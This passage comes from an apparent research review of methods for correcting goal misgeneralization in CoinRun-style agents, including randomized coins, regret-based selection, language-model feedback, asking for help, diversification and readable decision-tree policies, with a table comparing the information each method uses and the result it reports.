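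The controllers from the previous section, which trained on random-coin levels, did far better. One that received the raw picture used the supervisor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. But it needed rewards on those levels to learn this, so its result shows what good timing could achieve but doesn't show how to learn that timing without those rewards.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Controllers trained on the test levels usually did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features. CoinRun was one of the environments, but its test levels were harder than the training levels and the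 coin was not moved. The experiment therefore tested whether help makes up for missing skill, not whether it corrects a proxy goal.

Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to ask a human for missing information in database and software tasks. The agents learned to ask more of the necessary questions and fewer unnecessary ones, and training on either kind of task also helped on the other. Because the reward scored each question, the designers must already know what information is missing from the training tasks. In CoinRun, they would have to know in advance that the coin's location mattered.

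Diversification could give an agent a better signal for when to ask a person for help. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to a person wherever the functions disagree. An agent with both $R$ and $R'$ could ask as it approached a coin in mid-level, since the two rewards favour different actions there. Nobody appears to have tested this in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues warn that such an agent may ask too often if it waits for every hypothesis to agree, and useless hypotheses in the set would make this worse.

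### The information behind each result

| Method | Access to shifted levels | Reward or labels on them | Human or model judgement | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random coins in training (Langosco and colleagues) | 2% of training levels | Game's reward | None | Far fewer agents ran past the coin |
| Coins in the rightmost 20% (Shah and colleagues) | Small shifts in training | Game's reward | None | Agents got coins anywhere in the level |
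| Regret-based selection (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Rare training levels, or edits that create them | Game's reward | None | Sought the cheese at a 1% share, where ordinary training failed; one version did worse in Keys and Chests |
| Language-model feedback (Nait El Barj and Sautory) | 158 recorded attempts | 1,800 comparisons, no game reward | GPT-4, told the goal by a person | Better for seven region sizes, no gain with the cheese fixed |
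| Asking for help (Trinh and colleagues) | During the test only | Supervisor's actions | A trained agent in place of a person | Better than no help, but no better than asking at random |
| Diversification, ACE 2023 (Armstrong and colleagues) | 50 explored levels, then 100,000 training steps | None from the game | One human choice | 71.70% of coins, against 59.13% for a standard agent |

Readers cannot use the last column to rank the methods, because the experiments used different measures. On CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents reached the end without the coin, Armstrong and colleagues counted coins, and Trinh and colleagues plotted the average reward against the frequency of asking. The maze results are also on a different scale from the CoinRun results, because a CoinRun agent collects many coins by accident on its way to the right.

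The amount of training on shifted levels also differs. If random-coin levels take about as long to play as others, Langosco and colleagues' agents trained with 2% random-coin levels spent roughly 4 million steps on them, all with the true reward. The ACE agent trained on shifted levels for 100,000 steps with a learned reward. A fair comparison would give every method the same levels and number of steps, then measure how much each gains from its extra information.

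The timing of the information may matter too. Random coins were part of training from the beginning, whereas ACE and the language model's feedback came after the agent had already trained with the proxy. If earlier goals persist as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, a late correction might fix the tested behaviour but leave some of the proxy in place elsewhere. Brown and Young did not test any of these remedies, so whether this happens with ACE or the language model's feedback still needs testing.

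A designer with no shifted levels cannot use most of these methods, including diversification, but could inspect the policy instead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains policies as readable decision trees. Its case study uses a grid game with the goal always in the top-right corner. Each branch of the tree checks for a particular object in a particular square near the agent, so a person can look for a branch that refers to the goal. This could reveal a proxy before anyone moves the goal, but it doesn't correct the policy. A tree that took CoinRun's pixels as input would also be much harder to read.

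Diversification has an advantage when designers have shifted levels, or recordings of them, but no rewards there. In CoinRun this restriction is artificial. The program that moves the coin can also detect when the character gets it, so the designers could reward the agent on 2% of levels. A household robot's cameras, however, might record thousands of unfamiliar situations that no program can score. Regret-based selection could not work from these recordings alone, because it calculates regret from the reward. Diversification could, if the goals differ in the recordings as often as the method's loss requires, and a person could then identify the intended goal by answering a few questions. A language model might do the same job if the designers can put the intended goal into words. Diversification would still be useful if the designers had not noticed that their training data fitted two goals,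 because comparing the hypotheses could reveal the second goal.
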